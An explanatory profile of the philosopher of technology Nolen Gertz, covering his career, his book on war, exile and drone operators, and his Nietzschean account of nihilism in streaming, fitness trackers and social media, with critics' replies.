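# Nolen Gertz: career, books and public views of a philosopher of technology

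## Who is Nolen Gertz, and how did he become a philosopher of technology?

Nolen Gertz is an American-trained philosopher at the University of Twente, a technical university in Enschede, the Netherlands. He writes about war, nihilism and technology, and has published three books: *The Philosophy of War and Exile* (2014), *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) and *Nihilism* (2019). In the press and on the radio, he mostly criticizes digital technology, especially social media and streaming services. In recent years he has also written about artificial intelligence.

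As a college freshman in Washington DC, Gertz was considering a career in politics. He did very badly on the first exam of a politics course because he had missed an entire question, and he pleaded to retake it. The professor got angry, then relented and told him to read a book and report on it instead. The book was Ray Monk's *Ludwig Wittgenstein: The Duty of Genius*, a biography of the Austrian philosopher. Gertz told this story to Michaela Nesvarova in *A philosopher’s job is to make people miserable*, an interview for U-Today, the university's news outlet. He credits the professor with having told him what to do with the rest of his life.

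It took a while to sink in. He went on to study journalism, but took so many philosophy classes on the side that the school eventually told him to move his master's degree to philosophy. This is his own account, given some twenty years later, and it may be a little neater than what happened.

Gertz did his doctorate at the New School for Social Research in New York, which took in refugee scholars from Europe in the 1930s and where Hannah Arendt and Hans Jonas later taught. While he was still working on it, he published an article on collective ethics and humanism in Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism, which the catalogue of the East Asian Journal of Philosophy dates to 2008. The University of Twente dates his doctorate to 1 June 2012. In his dissertation, he attacked just war theory, the moral rules for when states may start a war and how they may fight it. He later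 developed the dissertation into his first book.

Gertz then taught in the United States, as an instructor at Delta College in Michigan from 2012 to 2014 and then for a year as a visiting assistant professor at Pacific Lutheran University in Washington State. The University of Twente hired him in 2015 as an assistant professor of applied philosophy. He is now an associate professor, according to the university's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz interviewed about nihilism* (2026), though Commonweal's author page *Nolen Gertz* still lists him as an assistant professor.

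He is also a senior researcher at the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, which the four Dutch technical universities run together. In ESDIT (Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies), a research programme that several Dutch universities share, he coordinates the line of work on the human condition. The older 4TU profile *Nolen Gertz* shows that much of his early standing came from work on war. He coordinated a task force on risk, safety and security, and was a research associate in military ethics at the Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence, part of Case Western Reserve University in Ohio.

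### From lived experience to technology

According to the University of Twente, Gertz's research is at the intersection of political philosophy, existential phenomenology and the philosophy of technology. Phenomenology is philosophy that starts from lived experience. A phenomenologist studying the smartphone might begin with what it is like to wait for a train with one in your pocket, rather than with how its processor works. The existential branch, whose best-known writers include Martin Heidegger, Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, examines how people face freedom, responsibility and death.

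Gertz often uses Beauvoir's concept of ambiguity. He explained to Nesvarova that a human being is both a mind and a body, and so is free yet open to oppression. He applies this idea to design. If designers reward recycling with points and prizes, people may well recycle more, but Gertz doubts that the effect lasts. He thinks the scheme can backfire because it teaches people to care about points without increasing their concern for the environment.

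That example contains two claims. The first, about how long the effect lasts, is empirical, and phenomenology cannot settle it. The second is that a person who recycles for points has not come to care about the environment, which could be true even if recycling rates stayed high for decades. This second claim will not matter to anyone who only wants to keep bottles out of the landfill. Gertz's objection matters to people who think the design of public life should address citizens as free agents. He and the design researcher Deger Ozkaramanli argue from that view in *Beauvoir versus Behavior Change*, a 2024 article in *Design Issues* that introduces existential ethics to the politics of design.

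The other main ingredient, local to Twente, is technological mediation, the view that technologies shape how people perceive and act, as well as serving their purposes. The American philosopher Don Ihde classified the relations people have with their devices, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, for many years a professor at Twente, built a theory on that work. Verbeek's standard example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which produces a picture but also presents the fetus as a possible patient and gives the parents a decision to make. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists among the department's publications a 2018 article in which Verbeek, Hedwig te Molder and Bas de Boer apply the idea to scientific instruments.

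In *Another word for nihilism could be suicide* (2019), Nesvarova asked Gertz why nihilism appealed to him, and he went back to his war book, which he had written to understand why so many soldiers kill themselves. By this account, nihilism was his subject before technology was, and he later found most of it in technology. The dates also fit a second explanation, that he turned to technology because he joined this department. The two explanations can both be true, and they overlap on the topic of military drones.

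### The argument about drones

Gertz gave his fullest account of his views on drones to Rense Kuipers for *Drones*, a September 2018 U-Today feature. He was the only philosopher in it, alongside engineers, a lawyer and an earth-observation researcher. His first worry is that drones make war politically easier to start and continue, because a government no longer has to send soldiers. He expects the result to be endless war.

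His second worry, which draws on phenomenology, concerns the operator. A surveillance drone can follow one person for more than a month. From the other side of the world, the operator learns that person's routine hour by hour but sees only a white dot from above. Gertz calls this a paradox of humanizing and dehumanizing at once, an intimacy that no earlier battlefield offered. After a strike, the operator keeps watching as the body loses its heat.

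Firing the missile involves what Ihde called an embodiment relation, in which a device works as an extension of the user's body, as glasses or a cane do. Gertz thinks the military encourages this relation. Operators wear flight jackets, the clock on the wall shows Baghdad time, and a camera on the tip of the rocket lets them see what they hit. Embodiment makes a person feel powerful, but the user attends to what the device lets him do and forgets that he could not do it without the device. Gertz therefore rejects the usual defence of drones and guns, that they are neutral tools used well or badly depending on the character of the user. In his view, the tool has already changed what its user notices and wants.

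He also fears that operators suffer more post-traumatic stress than ordinary soldiers, while other troops look down on them as "cubicle warriors". Kuipers reports no figures to support this concern. Gertz rejects the technology outright. He complains that companies release every new device first and repair it later, and that nobody proposes not doing it at all.

His colleagues disagreed. Hans Heerkens, who works on unmanned cargo aircraft, pointed out that a car is also a potential murder weapon, but drivers rarely use it as one. Norman Kerle, who surveys disaster areas, said that any technology, including medicine, can be misused, and that drones will develop whether or not anyone objects. He uses them after earthquakes to find cracks and holes in buildings, damage that satellites cannot see well enough from straight above.

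Heerkens and Kerle both assume that tools are neutral, the view Gertz had just attacked, so their replies only partly answer him. But Kerle's own work raises a problem for Gertz that Kerle did not press. A drone over a collapsed street also mediates by making some things more noticeable and hiding others, and the people under the rubble are better off for it. Mediation means that a technology will shape its user, but not necessarily for the worse. To show that armed drones do harm in this way, Gertz has to rely on his beliefs about killing at a distance. His case against armed drones can survive this objection, but a case for banning drones in general would need much more support.

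### A philosopher among engineers

Much of Gertz's work at Twente is teaching people who will build things. His courses for 2025/26 include Philosophy of Technology, Society, Politics and Technology, and a project course on the relation between people and products. He also takes part in technical research. The University of Twente lists HOLDEN, on the ethical design of holography with dense wireless networks, as his current project. In 2024 he and two colleagues presented a paper on imaging with radio waves at an engineering conference on factory automation. They used techno-moral scenarios, which are short, plausible stories about how a device and people's moral expectations might change each other. Engineers can read these stories before the device exists, while its design is still easy to change.

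Gertz begins his classes by telling students that he doesn't understand the topic either and hopes they will leave as confused as he is. According to U-Today's *Meet the teacher Nolen Gertz* (2018), he makes them read line by line because he thinks schools have taught them only to scan. He dislikes grading but does it strictly, because he thinks a class in which everyone gets an A no longer means anything. The hardest part of teaching for him is asking students to look up from their own screens to look at his, which he admits is a mixed message from a philosopher of technology.

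Colleagues often ask him to teach scientific integrity as well. He teaches that a scientist who commits fraud is not a scientist, just as someone who operates with a chainsaw is not a doctor. The comparison is a good way to show students what is at stake, but as an account of fraud it removes the problem by definition. The person who faked the data still has the post, the laboratory and the doctoral students, and the university has to deal with that person whatever it calls him.

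Gertz does not consider himself a scientist. Philosophy, he told Nesvarova, is "a psychological disorder that you’re born with", and he wants his work to make people miserable. He argues that anyone who looks squarely at a world with war, poverty and a changing climate will feel bad, so people who insist on feeling good have to look away and won't change anything. Misery must therefore come before any improvement. He does not say that it is enough, and it plainly isn't, since miserable people also give up. He offers them questions, such as why anyone thinks it normal to spend a whole weekend on Netflix or to shut out a public place with a phone and headphones.

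This conflicts with the way universities pay for research. At Twente, a philosopher who wants doctoral students has to win grants to employ them, and Gertz finds that the application forms include questions about equipment and methodology. He has applied several times for about one and a half million euros, felt embarrassed to ask for so much to do philosophy, and was almost relieved to be turned down. In one failed bid, to the European Research Council in 2018, he proposed to study apps and devices meant to help with depression, which he suspected of making it worse. That project would have needed evidence about patients, and a grant would have been a reasonable way to get it.

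He is just as wary of "impact", which he thinks mostly means grant money. When he raised it with his dean, she suggested that work has impact if it makes people happy, and he answered that his does the opposite. Yet he sits on boards and committees, and he ended the same interview by saying that he tries to have impact. He used to tell designers that what they were making was wrong and that fixing it was not his job. He came to think that this answer was not good enough, and in his work on the politics of design he tries to give a better one.

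### In the press and on the air

Gertz has written for *The Atlantic*, *The Washington Post* and the website of the Australian broadcaster ABC. His journalism has covered military robots, humanitarian drones and Facebook, according to 4TU. The BBC World Service and Austrian public radio have interviewed him, and he gave a TEDx talk in Frankfurt on Nietzsche, nihilism and technology.

In March 2019 Gertz appeared twice on *Inside Story*, Al Jazeera's discussion programme. The first panel, on 9 March, discussed the pressure on social media companies to stop the spread of fake content. The University of Twente lists this appearance, *Is enough being done to stop misinformation online?*, under nihilism as well as social media. The second panel, on 16 March, discussed whether anyone can stop hate speech online. The day before, a gunman had attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and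 streamed the killing on Facebook.

His Twitter account, @ethicistforhire, brought him some readers. Wes del Val, who interviewed him for *The Nihilist Smiled* in the fashion and culture magazine *032c* in spring 2020, had followed it for years. Del Val quoted a tweet describing a quarantine routine of social distancing in the morning and existential distancing by night. Asked about the mood on the platform, Gertz described people who wanted to cry and people who wanted to laugh, "but mostly those who want to scream". In 2019 he told Nesvarova that he uses Facebook and subscribes to Netflix though he publishes criticism of Facebook and attacks Netflix, and that *Nihilism* was in that sense a self-help book.

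Gertz might expect some of his audiences to disagree with him. In *The Nihilism and Philosophy of Technology*, a podcast episode from Singularity, which teaches business leaders about emerging technology, he proposed that technology keeps people comfortable while the world burns. HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival of philosophy and music, has a speaker page for him. On 26 March 2026 he was a guest on *The Colin McEnroe Show*, an American public radio programme, for Connecticut Public's *How nihilism can help us find meaning in this moment* (2026), an hour-long episode that covered nihilism in topics from the internet to children's books.

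## What did Gertz argue about war and the suffering of soldiers?

In *The Philosophy of War and Exile* (2014), Gertz tries to explain why people who have fought in a war often cannot live in peace afterwards. He thinks exile describes their condition better than trauma does, though the usual explanation is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). By exile he means the loss of a moral world that the combatant once shared with everyone else, and he holds civilians and philosophers partly responsible for the suffering this loss causes.

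Gertz first made this argument in his dissertation, where, according to the University of Twente's summary, he claimed that the common morality behind just war theory is unrealistic and contributes to combatants' suffering. His blog's *about me* page lists a May 2013 debate with Michael Neu at the University of Brighton titled "Why Just War Theory is Completely Idiotic". He argues more patiently in the book than that title suggests.

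### Common morality and its defenders

Just war theory has two main sets of rules, one for deciding to go to war and one for fighting it. Going to war requires, among other things, a just cause, a legitimate authority and the right intention. Once the fighting starts, soldiers may attack enemy combatants but not civilians, must keep any harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain, and must do no more damage than necessary. Michael Walzer, the American political theorist whose work dominates the modern theory, developed his views while protesting against the Vietnam War, in the aftermath of the My Lai massacre. He wanted to deny soldiers and politicians the excuse that nobody can judge a war without having been there.

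That required a standard that soldiers and civilians share, which just war theorists call common morality. As Gertz reconstructs it, Walzer reasons that people share a morality because they live in one world and have the same tools for perceiving and judging it. Walzer admits that this is an assumption but adds that opting out is hard and that "only the wicked and the simple make the attempt".

Gertz objects that this last remark insults the doubter without answering him. He compares it to George W. Bush's insistence that people were either with the United States or with the terrorists, and he suspects that common morality rests mostly on peer pressure. He draws on John Stuart Mill, who held that people obey moral rules because of an internal sanction, conscience, or an external one, such as punishment. If common morality is part of being human, its sanction should be internal, but people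 who follow it for fear of looking inhuman are responding to an external one. He adds that just war theorists put far more work into deciding how to punish combatants than into trusting their consciences.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Every state punishes murder even though most people feel an inner horror of it, so the existence of punishments is little evidence about whether people have consciences. Matthew Hallgarth, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2016, had defended a rival view in his dissertation, *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics* (2003). According to Gert, people use a common moral system implicitly, much as competent speakers use a grammar they may be unable to state. Gertz points out that television viewers, professors, politicians and young recruits have little in common in how they talk about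 war. This is unsurprising on Gert's view, since people can share a moral system and still disagree, just as people who share a grammar can disagree about everything they discuss.

Gertz has a better argument about intentions. Augustine held that a soldier can kill without lust because he acts as an agent of the law, and that God can see whether a particular soldier has done so. Modern just war theorists still require right intention but no longer appeal to God, so they have to assume that common morality enables civilians to know what soldiers intend. Gertz doubts that it does. He thinks the dilemmas of combat are mainly about identity, because soldiers wonder who they are if they can do what combat requires and how the others will see them if they can't.

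Gertz believes the theory adds to a soldier's suffering when he comes home. His own state has trained him to do what common morality forbids, and the people around him regard the killing as an exception that is now over. He may have concluded in combat that this morality was hollow. If he says so, they can call him wicked or ill.

### From trauma to exile

*Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting*, a recent article on military ethics, links PTSD in combatants to highly stressful events, especially threats to their own lives or the death or injury of people nearby. Gertz objects that many sufferers do not fit this pattern, because they are haunted by something they did to others. Their condition is usually called moral injury. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* traces it to a person's conclusion that he has violated his deepest moral convictions.

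Gertz also argues that morality itself can be injured. The veteran in exile accuses himself of breaking moral rules and no longer believes they have the authority everyone else gives them.

Guilt and exile call for different responses. A guilty person still belongs to the shared moral world and can hope for forgiveness. Philipp Gisbertz-Astolfi discusses the possibility of self-forgiveness in *Moral Injury* (2025), an issue of the journal Ethics and Armed Forces. But forgiveness can't do much to help someone who no longer recognizes the rule he broke. Gertz's evidence, that many soldiers suffer over what they did, fits guilt at least as well as exile. It may count against him, because a person tormented by having killed seems to feel the internal sanction that Gertz doubted. To make the case for exile, he needs evidence of veterans who are troubled because they no longer believe in the rules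 they broke, and a way to distinguish them from veterans who feel guilty.

Gertz argues that nobody, civilian or veteran, is fully at home in the world. Everyday life feels like home to civilians only because they avoid noticing what it depends on. Combatants lose that comfort, and civilians protect their own by treating the veteran's experience as a disorder, or by calling him a hero, which also sets him apart and spares them from asking what they did to put him in combat. Gertz later treated this kind of evasion as nihilism.

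Gertz argues that trying to hide from this homelessness is an underlying cause of war. But if everyone is hiding, that can't explain why one country goes to war while its neighbour stays at peace for decades.

### Responsibility without praise and blame

Gertz takes much of his alternative from J. Glenn Gray, an American philosopher who served in the Second World War and wrote about what combat was like. According to *The Philosophy of War and Exile* (2022), a blog summary with the same title as the book, a soldier in battle can experience a kind of ecstasy, in which his comrades, his orders and the fighting absorb him and his conscience goes quiet. Then he receives an order to kill and realizes that he could refuse. His conscience comes back, and he feels guilt for his own acts, for the state that sent him and for a species that can enjoy war.

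Gertz concludes from this that responsibility is "a matter of identity rather than of morality". On his account, a person becomes responsible by becoming someone who can be what a situation calls for. In the book's abstract, he says that his theory centres on embodiment and mortality, whereas the usual theories centre on praise and blame. It starts from the fact that people, including the enemy, have bodies, can be hurt and will die.

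Gertz's first test case is torture, which philosophers often discuss through the story of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is. They ask whether a good person may torture him. Gertz thinks the story leaves out how people become torturers. A regime recruits them, sometimes under threat of death, and trains them, sometimes by torturing them first, until the work is routine and feels like a duty. Torturers and their victims can end up with similar symptoms. Gertz also holds the wider public responsible, because it is willing to sacrifice both torturers and victims to keep its own conscience untroubled.

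That describes torture better than the bomb story does, but it leaves a practical problem. Gertz agrees that somebody has to curtail crimes and prevent atrocities. A court that tries to do so must distinguish the recruit who tortured from the recruit who refused, and finding everyone responsible does little to help. His theory can show who else bears responsibility, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do with the person on trial. Gertz evidently saw more work to do on the theory, since Case Western Reserve University's *Dr. Nolen Gertz* page describes him as working on an expansion of it.

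### The drone operator

Gertz was writing about military technology several years before he joined Twente. He gave a talk called "Technology and Suffering in War" in December 2010 and published an article on the psychology and ethics of unmanned warfare in 2011. His interest in technology therefore didn't begin in the department at Twente, though working there may have sustained it.

In the book he argues against the idea that flying a drone is like playing a video game. *Drone Personnel* (2017) collects several versions of this idea. Joseph Pugliese writes of a "causal disconnect" between the operator and the killing, and Medea Benjamin warns that working entirely through screens and remote audio can make it harder to tell the virtual from the real. If they are right, distance should make killing easier.

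Gertz answers that a drone operator's physical distance from a target is a poor guide to how distant the operator feels. He argues, as he later did to Kuipers, that the operator has an intimacy with the target, and he attributes this partly to "the dazzling clarity of the drone's optics". In his view, the tension between closeness and distance leaves the operator "no room for escapism".

He also argues that the video-game picture rests on a philosophical mistake. The public imagines the operator as a mind giving instructions from a safe room while a machine elsewhere does the killing. This repeats Descartes's division between mind and body, with the drone as the body. But the operator sees and acts through the drone, another example of Ihde's embodiment relation, so he experiences the killing as his own act.

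Unlike an infantryman, who goes away to war and comes back, a drone operator drives home every day, and his neighbours may think he has been playing games. When operators try to describe their trauma, people mock them. The case matters so much to Gertz's theory because it shows that someone can be in exile without being physically absent.

Gertz argues that the drone brings its operator closer to the killing while letting everyone else believe that nobody was really there, so the same technology can both strengthen and weaken a sense of responsibility. His chapter title takes the phrase "prosthetic gods" from Freud, who used it for human beings who have gained great powers from their tools without becoming happier. Gertz's later work is mainly about what a device lets its user do and what it lets the user or others avoid facing.

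In the book, the clarity of the picture matters a great deal, but Gertz told Kuipers in a 2018 interview that the operator sees only a white dot. Both descriptions may be accurate for different cameras or heights. If the dot is typical, though, the intimacy must come from watching for long hours and knowing the person's habits, and image quality matters much less than the book suggests.

Later research gives him some support. In *Drone Pilots*, Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari studied US Air Force drone personnel, partly through their private diaries, and found that the technology creates intimacy at a distance. They focused on how it disrupts the moral values that make work meaningful, which is close to Gertz's concern. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019) are more cautious. They describe two stock figures, the restrained hero with deep psychological wounds and the trigger-happy joystick warrior,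 and observe that first-person accounts only occasionally support either. Gertz's operator looks a lot like the wounded hero. His analysis can explain why such a person would suffer, but it doesn't show how many operators do.

In the same chapter, Gertz discusses cyberwarriors as another group whose supposedly virtual work can be real warfare. The argument seems harder to make for them, because someone who disables a computer network may never see the people this harms, and so may have no intimacy with them to offset the distance.

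### Could a doctor accept all this?

A psychiatrist could agree with nearly everything above and still treat patients. A veteran who can't sleep needs help sleeping, whatever his nightmares reveal about civilian morality. Philosophy might explain what the suffering is about while medicine explains how to relieve it. In that case, Gertz has no reason to replace the concept of trauma with that of exile.

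In her *Book review* (2015) for the London School of Economics, Esther Adaire, a doctoral student in modern European history, explains that in the book Gertz questions whether the normal life to which treatment returns veterans should be the standard, not "whether PTSD exists". He writes that the diagnosis treats "our fears of having to face the truth of our everyday lives". Adaire finds this persuasive and calls the book a compelling resource. She states no reservations, but she expects it to appeal to readers who already know a range of theory, which probably excludes most veterans.

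The reply works against a therapist who measures success by how well a veteran fits back in, but not against one who only wants him to sleep. The publisher's summary of *The Philosophy of War and Exile* makes the bolder claim that philosophy explains combatants' suffering better than psychology does. The blog summary goes further, attributing the high suicide rate among American veterans to the way others persist in seeing them as patients. Testing that causal claim would require comparing veterans who received treatment with similar veterans who did not.

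People concerned with soldiers' care have taken up part of Gertz's complaint. *The War You Never Leave* (2025), an article on Military.com, acknowledges that treatments built around fear do not fully suit drone crews and calls for care that addresses moral injury. It proposes routine counselling after missions and mandatory rotation, since some operators have logged thousands of hours in combat roles. Gertz could still object to this remedy even if he welcomed the diagnosis, because counselling operators requires nothing of the public that sent them.

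Others think his kind of argument could do harm. *Conceptualizations of War and Moral Injury*, an article in the US Air Force's strategy journal *Æther*, warns that a culture which sees war as entirely evil, or as outside morality, makes the work of therapists, spiritual carers and commanders harder. Gertz thinks the moral framework causes the suffering, while the article attributes it to the lack of one. They may be describing different veterans. A veteran who still believes in the rules might be greatly relieved to hear that he kept them, but hearing this would mean nothing to one who has stopped believing in them.

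Gertz came closer to a practical proposal in *Military Professionalism and PTSD* (2017). Military academies had responded to misconduct by putting more emphasis on professionalism. Drawing again on Gray, Gertz argued for "soldier-artists" and suggested that the military's most pressing problem is a lack of trust. This fits his complaint that just war theorists would rather plan punishments than rely on soldiers' consciences. But the misconduct gave the academies some reason not to begin with trust.

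## What does Gertz mean by nihilism, and how does he think technology feeds it?

Gertz uses "nihilism" to mean the evasion of reality. In his war book, he accused civilians of ignoring what their comfort depends on. In *Nihilism* (2019), a short introduction from MIT Press, he accuses nearly everyone of evasion, including cheerful, devout and politically committed people. A year earlier, in *Nihilism and Technology* (2018), he had argued that streaming services, fitness trackers and social networks encourage this evasion.

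Most people use "nihilism" to mean a belief. In the Irish Times interview *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, Gertz listed the usual versions: that there is no real knowledge, no right and wrong, no meaning to the universe or no meaning to life. He prefers to define nihilism as evasiveness, a definition he takes from Nietzsche. As Ansgar Allen points out in a review of *Nihilism* for Full Stop, Gertz's definition makes a philosopher who argues that life has meaning more likely to be a nihilist than one who argues that it has none, because the first may be looking outside his life for guidance on how to live it.

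Gertz also finds nihilism in small talk. When asked what they have been up to, people often answer "nothing", and everyone understands them to mean nothing worth mentioning. Gertz thinks the answer also shows that they have filled their day with things they don't think amount to anything, and that they feel those things should have mattered.

### Pessimists, cynics and the apathetic

In *What Nihilism Is Not*, an excerpt from the book, Gertz distinguishes nihilists from pessimists. A pessimist knows that he despairs, and Gertz imagines one who falls down a well and refuses rescue because everyone is going to die anyway. A nihilist has the same reasons for despair but hides from them, sometimes without knowing it. Gertz's example is a scene in *Annie Hall* in which Woody Allen's character asks a happy-looking couple how they manage it. The woman answers that she is shallow and has no ideas,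 and the man says he is the same. Gertz calls Allen's character the pessimist and the couple the nihilists. He concludes that nihilism is closer to optimism than to pessimism, since people who trust that everything will work out have no need to do anything.

Cynics distrust other people's motives, so they reject the comforting beliefs that nihilists need. In Plato's *Republic*, the cynic Thrasymachus says that justice is a trick the strong play on the weak. Socrates eventually answers him with claims about what injustice does to the soul. Gertz thinks this appeal to an invisible world reveals Socrates's nihilism. He draws that conclusion much too quickly, because Socrates may be wrong about the soul without using it to hide from the visible world.

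Gertz distinguishes nihilism from apathy because nihilists can have strong feelings, though about things that are nothing. He illustrates this with Nietzsche's attack on pity. Someone who pities the needy gets to feel powerful, avoids noticing that he may only have been luckier, and helps individuals without asking what made them poor. Gertz doesn't recommend apathy either. He thinks people who train themselves to feel nothing, as in popular versions of Stoicism, are evading their own feelings.

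Querido (2021), in *Thinking about Thinking Nothing*, praised these distinctions but could not see how a character like Lisa Simpson came to count as a nihilist. John Mullen, in his review of *Nihilism*, noted that Gertz never gives a formal definition. The glossary entry for the word is a joke about readers who want complicated ideas reduced to one sentence at the back of the book. The lack of a definition matters because, if optimism, charity, irony and meditation can all be evasions, a reader needs some way to tell when they are. Gertz's usual test is to ask people for their reasons and see whether they have any. But plenty of happy people are bad at explaining why they are happy, and that doesn't show that they are evading anything.

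Gertz told Nesvarova that he tries to fight nihilism, for the same reason he wants his work to make people miserable. When del Val asked him for a great nihilistic aphorism, he offered "Don't worry, be happy."

### God, the priests and two kinds of nihilism

Nietzsche's most famous statement on nihilism comes from a story he published in 1882, in which a madman runs into a marketplace looking for God. The crowd laughs at him, and he tells them that God is dead and that they have killed him. They have already stopped believing, but they haven't noticed that their morals and their sense of what life is for depended on the belief. In his 2025 essay *Returning to Church Won't Save Us from Nihilism*, Gertz explains that Nietzsche saw this loss of belief as a chance for people to decide for themselves what to value, but feared that they would make new gods instead.

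Nietzsche's ascetic priest is a religious leader who treats suffering by teaching self-denial, which soothes people without curing them. As Gertz reads Nietzsche, the priests' methods kept society from destroying itself but made its nihilism worse, which is why Nietzsche compared priests to bad doctors.

Passive nihilists live by whatever values are around them, Christian or consumerist, without asking whether they believe in them. Active nihilists attack inherited values to make room for their own. Nietzsche drew this distinction in a notebook passage that the endnotes to Hindawi's Arabic edition of *Nihilism* date to 1887. Gertz can both fight nihilism and recommend it because he wants active nihilism to cure the passive kind. The introduction to Alex Silk's *Nietzsche and overcoming nihilism* contrasts Gertz, who would have people embrace nihilism, with Nietzsche, who wanted them to overcome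 it. If active nihilism is a cure, the two positions are closer than this contrast suggests.

In an essay quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *What We're Reading* (2021), Gertz writes that anyone who thinks about an idea for long enough will start to doubt it, and then to doubt whether other people care if it is true. The person then has a choice to keep thinking and risk alienation from society, or to stop and risk alienation from reality.

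One worry about active nihilism is that people who set out to destroy values may destroy other things too. Russia's Nihilists assassinated the tsar in 1881. Gertz doesn't think they lacked convictions. In the 2025 essay, he says they wanted to find out what was worth believing in by seeing what could survive destruction. In *Nihilism and Nazism*, Gertz (2025) considers the harder case of Nazism. Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi official, claimed in 1939 that the Nazis were nihilists because they had no goal except destruction. Arendt held that a specific racial ideology drove them, and she warned against calling them nihilists. Gertz compares Rauschning and Arendt to better understand both Nazism and nihilism. Even if Arendt is right about the ideology, the Nazis could still be nihilists by Gertz's definition, because someone can cling to an ideology to avoid reality.

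### Five ways to avoid suffering

Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals* describes five methods priests use to dull suffering. Gertz gives each a modern name and a chapter in *Nihilism and Technology*, with titles such as "Ecce Hulu" and "The Uber Mensch".

| Nietzsche's method | What people avoid | Gertz's modern form | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hypnosis | Pain and their own thoughts | Techno-hypnosis | Netflix, YouTube |
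| Mechanical activity | Making decisions | Data-driven activity | Fitbit, Amazon warehouses |
| Petty pleasures | Feeling powerless | Pleasure economics | Kickstarter, Tinder |
| Herd instinct | Being alone | Herd networking | Facebook, Twitter |
| Orgies of feeling | Being accountable | Orgies of clicking | Trolling, online shaming |

Gertz sees technology companies as the new priests. As John Sullins summarizes the argument in his review of *Nihilism and Technology*, technologists make people ashamed of their human weaknesses and then sell them apps to overcome those weaknesses.

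Gertz is equally interested in the customers. In *Why we don't want freedom of choice*, an interview with Leiden University's newspaper Mare, he pointed out that Netflix first presented itself as a gigantic library. The company then learned that its viewers preferred recommendations and autoplay. Gertz thinks they wanted to escape the work of choosing.

The chapter on petty pleasures relies on Nietzsche's view of pity. A Kickstarter backer looks through people asking for money and decides who deserves it, as a rich patron once did. Gertz includes Tinder too, though nobody there is asking for charity. Very few swipes lead to a date, so he infers that users mostly enjoy judging people, which Nietzsche would have called the pleasure of cruelty. In passages James Poulos quotes in *Netflix and Nil* in The New Atlantis, Gertz adds that swiping gives people a rush of power but is also tedious. Another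 explanation for the low number of dates is that most people on a dating app are not a good match for each other, so even a user who sincerely wants to meet someone may reject hundreds of strangers.

In herd networking, people escape loneliness by joining a crowd, but they give up some of their independence. Gertz compares social networks to a religion with blank holy texts, since Facebook supplies an empty page for users to fill.

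Nietzsche thought the first four methods were relatively innocent but called orgies of feeling "guilty". An outburst of rage can hurt others, and the guilt that follows makes another outburst more likely. Online, thousands of people can ruin a stranger's career with only a few clicks each. Gertz argues that technologies that distracted people from suffering have in this way become a means of inflicting it.

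### The Fitbit

Suppose a woman buys a Fitbit because she wants to be healthier. She still has to decide how much exercise is enough, what she will give up for it and why she wants to be healthy. The tracker comes with a target of 10,000 steps a day, and once she accepts it, she can stop asking these questions and just walk. In Gertz's terms, she is following an order instead of making a decision, like an employee who does whatever the boss wants. This is a real relief, because making decisions is tiring.

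The harm comes later. Lantz Fleming Miller explains in *A Way out of Techno-limbo* that someone who focuses steadily on her health data may stop attending to her health. She might pace the kitchen at eleven at night to reach her step target when she would be better off asleep. The next day the count starts again from zero. Gertz thinks passive nihilists get stuck in a cycle like this, in which no improvement ever satisfies them and they never ask what "better" means.

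He also told Mare that the 10,000 figure has no foundation and could as easily be 5,000 or 15,000. This doesn't help his argument, because Fitbit could replace the arbitrary target with a well-founded one, and the wearer would then have even more reason to obey it. If obedience is the problem, he needs to explain why obeying a tracker is worse than obeying a physiotherapist. A woman who has thought about her health and then buys a tracker to hold herself to her decision hasn't evaded anything.

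### "Google is dead"

In his last chapter, Gertz argues that search engines, digital maps and virtual assistants have taken over jobs that people once left to God. They also change what people mean by good and evil. According to Miller's summary, evil becomes whatever gets in the way of results. Gertz hopes that people will one day announce that Google is dead and that they have killed it. He means that people would lose their faith in Google, even though it could still make enormous profits, just as churches still stood in Nietzsche's Europe.

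He thinks this loss of faith has begun. People who learned what Google was doing in China, he told The Irish Times, began to wonder what the company meant by its motto "Don't be evil". But when users started a campaign to delete Facebook, journalists immediately asked what the new Facebook should be. Similarly, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many of the people who left went to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. Gertz would say they were looking for a new god, though they may just have wanted to keep talking to their friends.

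Gertz expects passive nihilism to lead to active nihilism, because people who are never satisfied by any improvement will eventually question the idea of improvement. Miller finds this unconvincing because people who hypnotize themselves and follow the herd seem less likely than others to question their values. As he puts it, "Passivity begets passivity." Gertz's own story about Facebook supports Miller, since the disappointed users looked for a replacement.

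### What the critics got right

Jon Greenaway (2018), in his review of *Nihilism and Technology*, found the book lively and convincing, largely because Gertz refuses to sort technologies into good and bad. Greenaway highlights what Gertz calls nihilism relations, in which people use devices as if they had no choice. For example, they say they can't believe they spent all day on the computer, when they could say they can't believe they aren't taking responsibility for it. Umbrello (2020), another reviewer, also admired the book and read it as closer to satire than to a dry academic text.

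Sullins enjoyed the satire too, but he complained that Gertz tries to fit Nietzsche's ideas everywhere, even where they may not apply. He also worried that the book could mislead newcomers to Nietzsche. Miller answers the worry about scholarship well by saying that Gertz uses Nietzsche as a guide, much as Dante used Virgil, and nobody reads the *Divine Comedy* to learn about Virgil. Sullins himself largely excuses Gertz on this point.

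The complaint that the theory doesn't fit all of Gertz's examples is harder to answer. His chapter on data-driven activity covers Amazon's warehouse workers as well as people who wear fitness trackers. Someone who buys a Fitbit may be avoiding a decision, but a warehouse worker follows the data because she would lose her job otherwise. A wish to escape the burden of freedom has very little to do with her behavior. Nietzsche's theory of motives doesn't explain her situation, but an account of who owns the warehouse might.

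Sullins's other main objection is that Gertz treats three philosophers of technology, Luciano Floridi, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Shannon Vallor, as if they were close to transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil. Gertz connects them by responding to Vallor's claim that people have always let the things they make reshape them. He argues that people want this because they don't want the reality they find themselves in. But Sullins is right to object, because someone can observe that tools shape people without wanting to escape being human. Sullins also quotes Vallor asking what transhumanists want to free people *for*, which is close to Gertz's own question.

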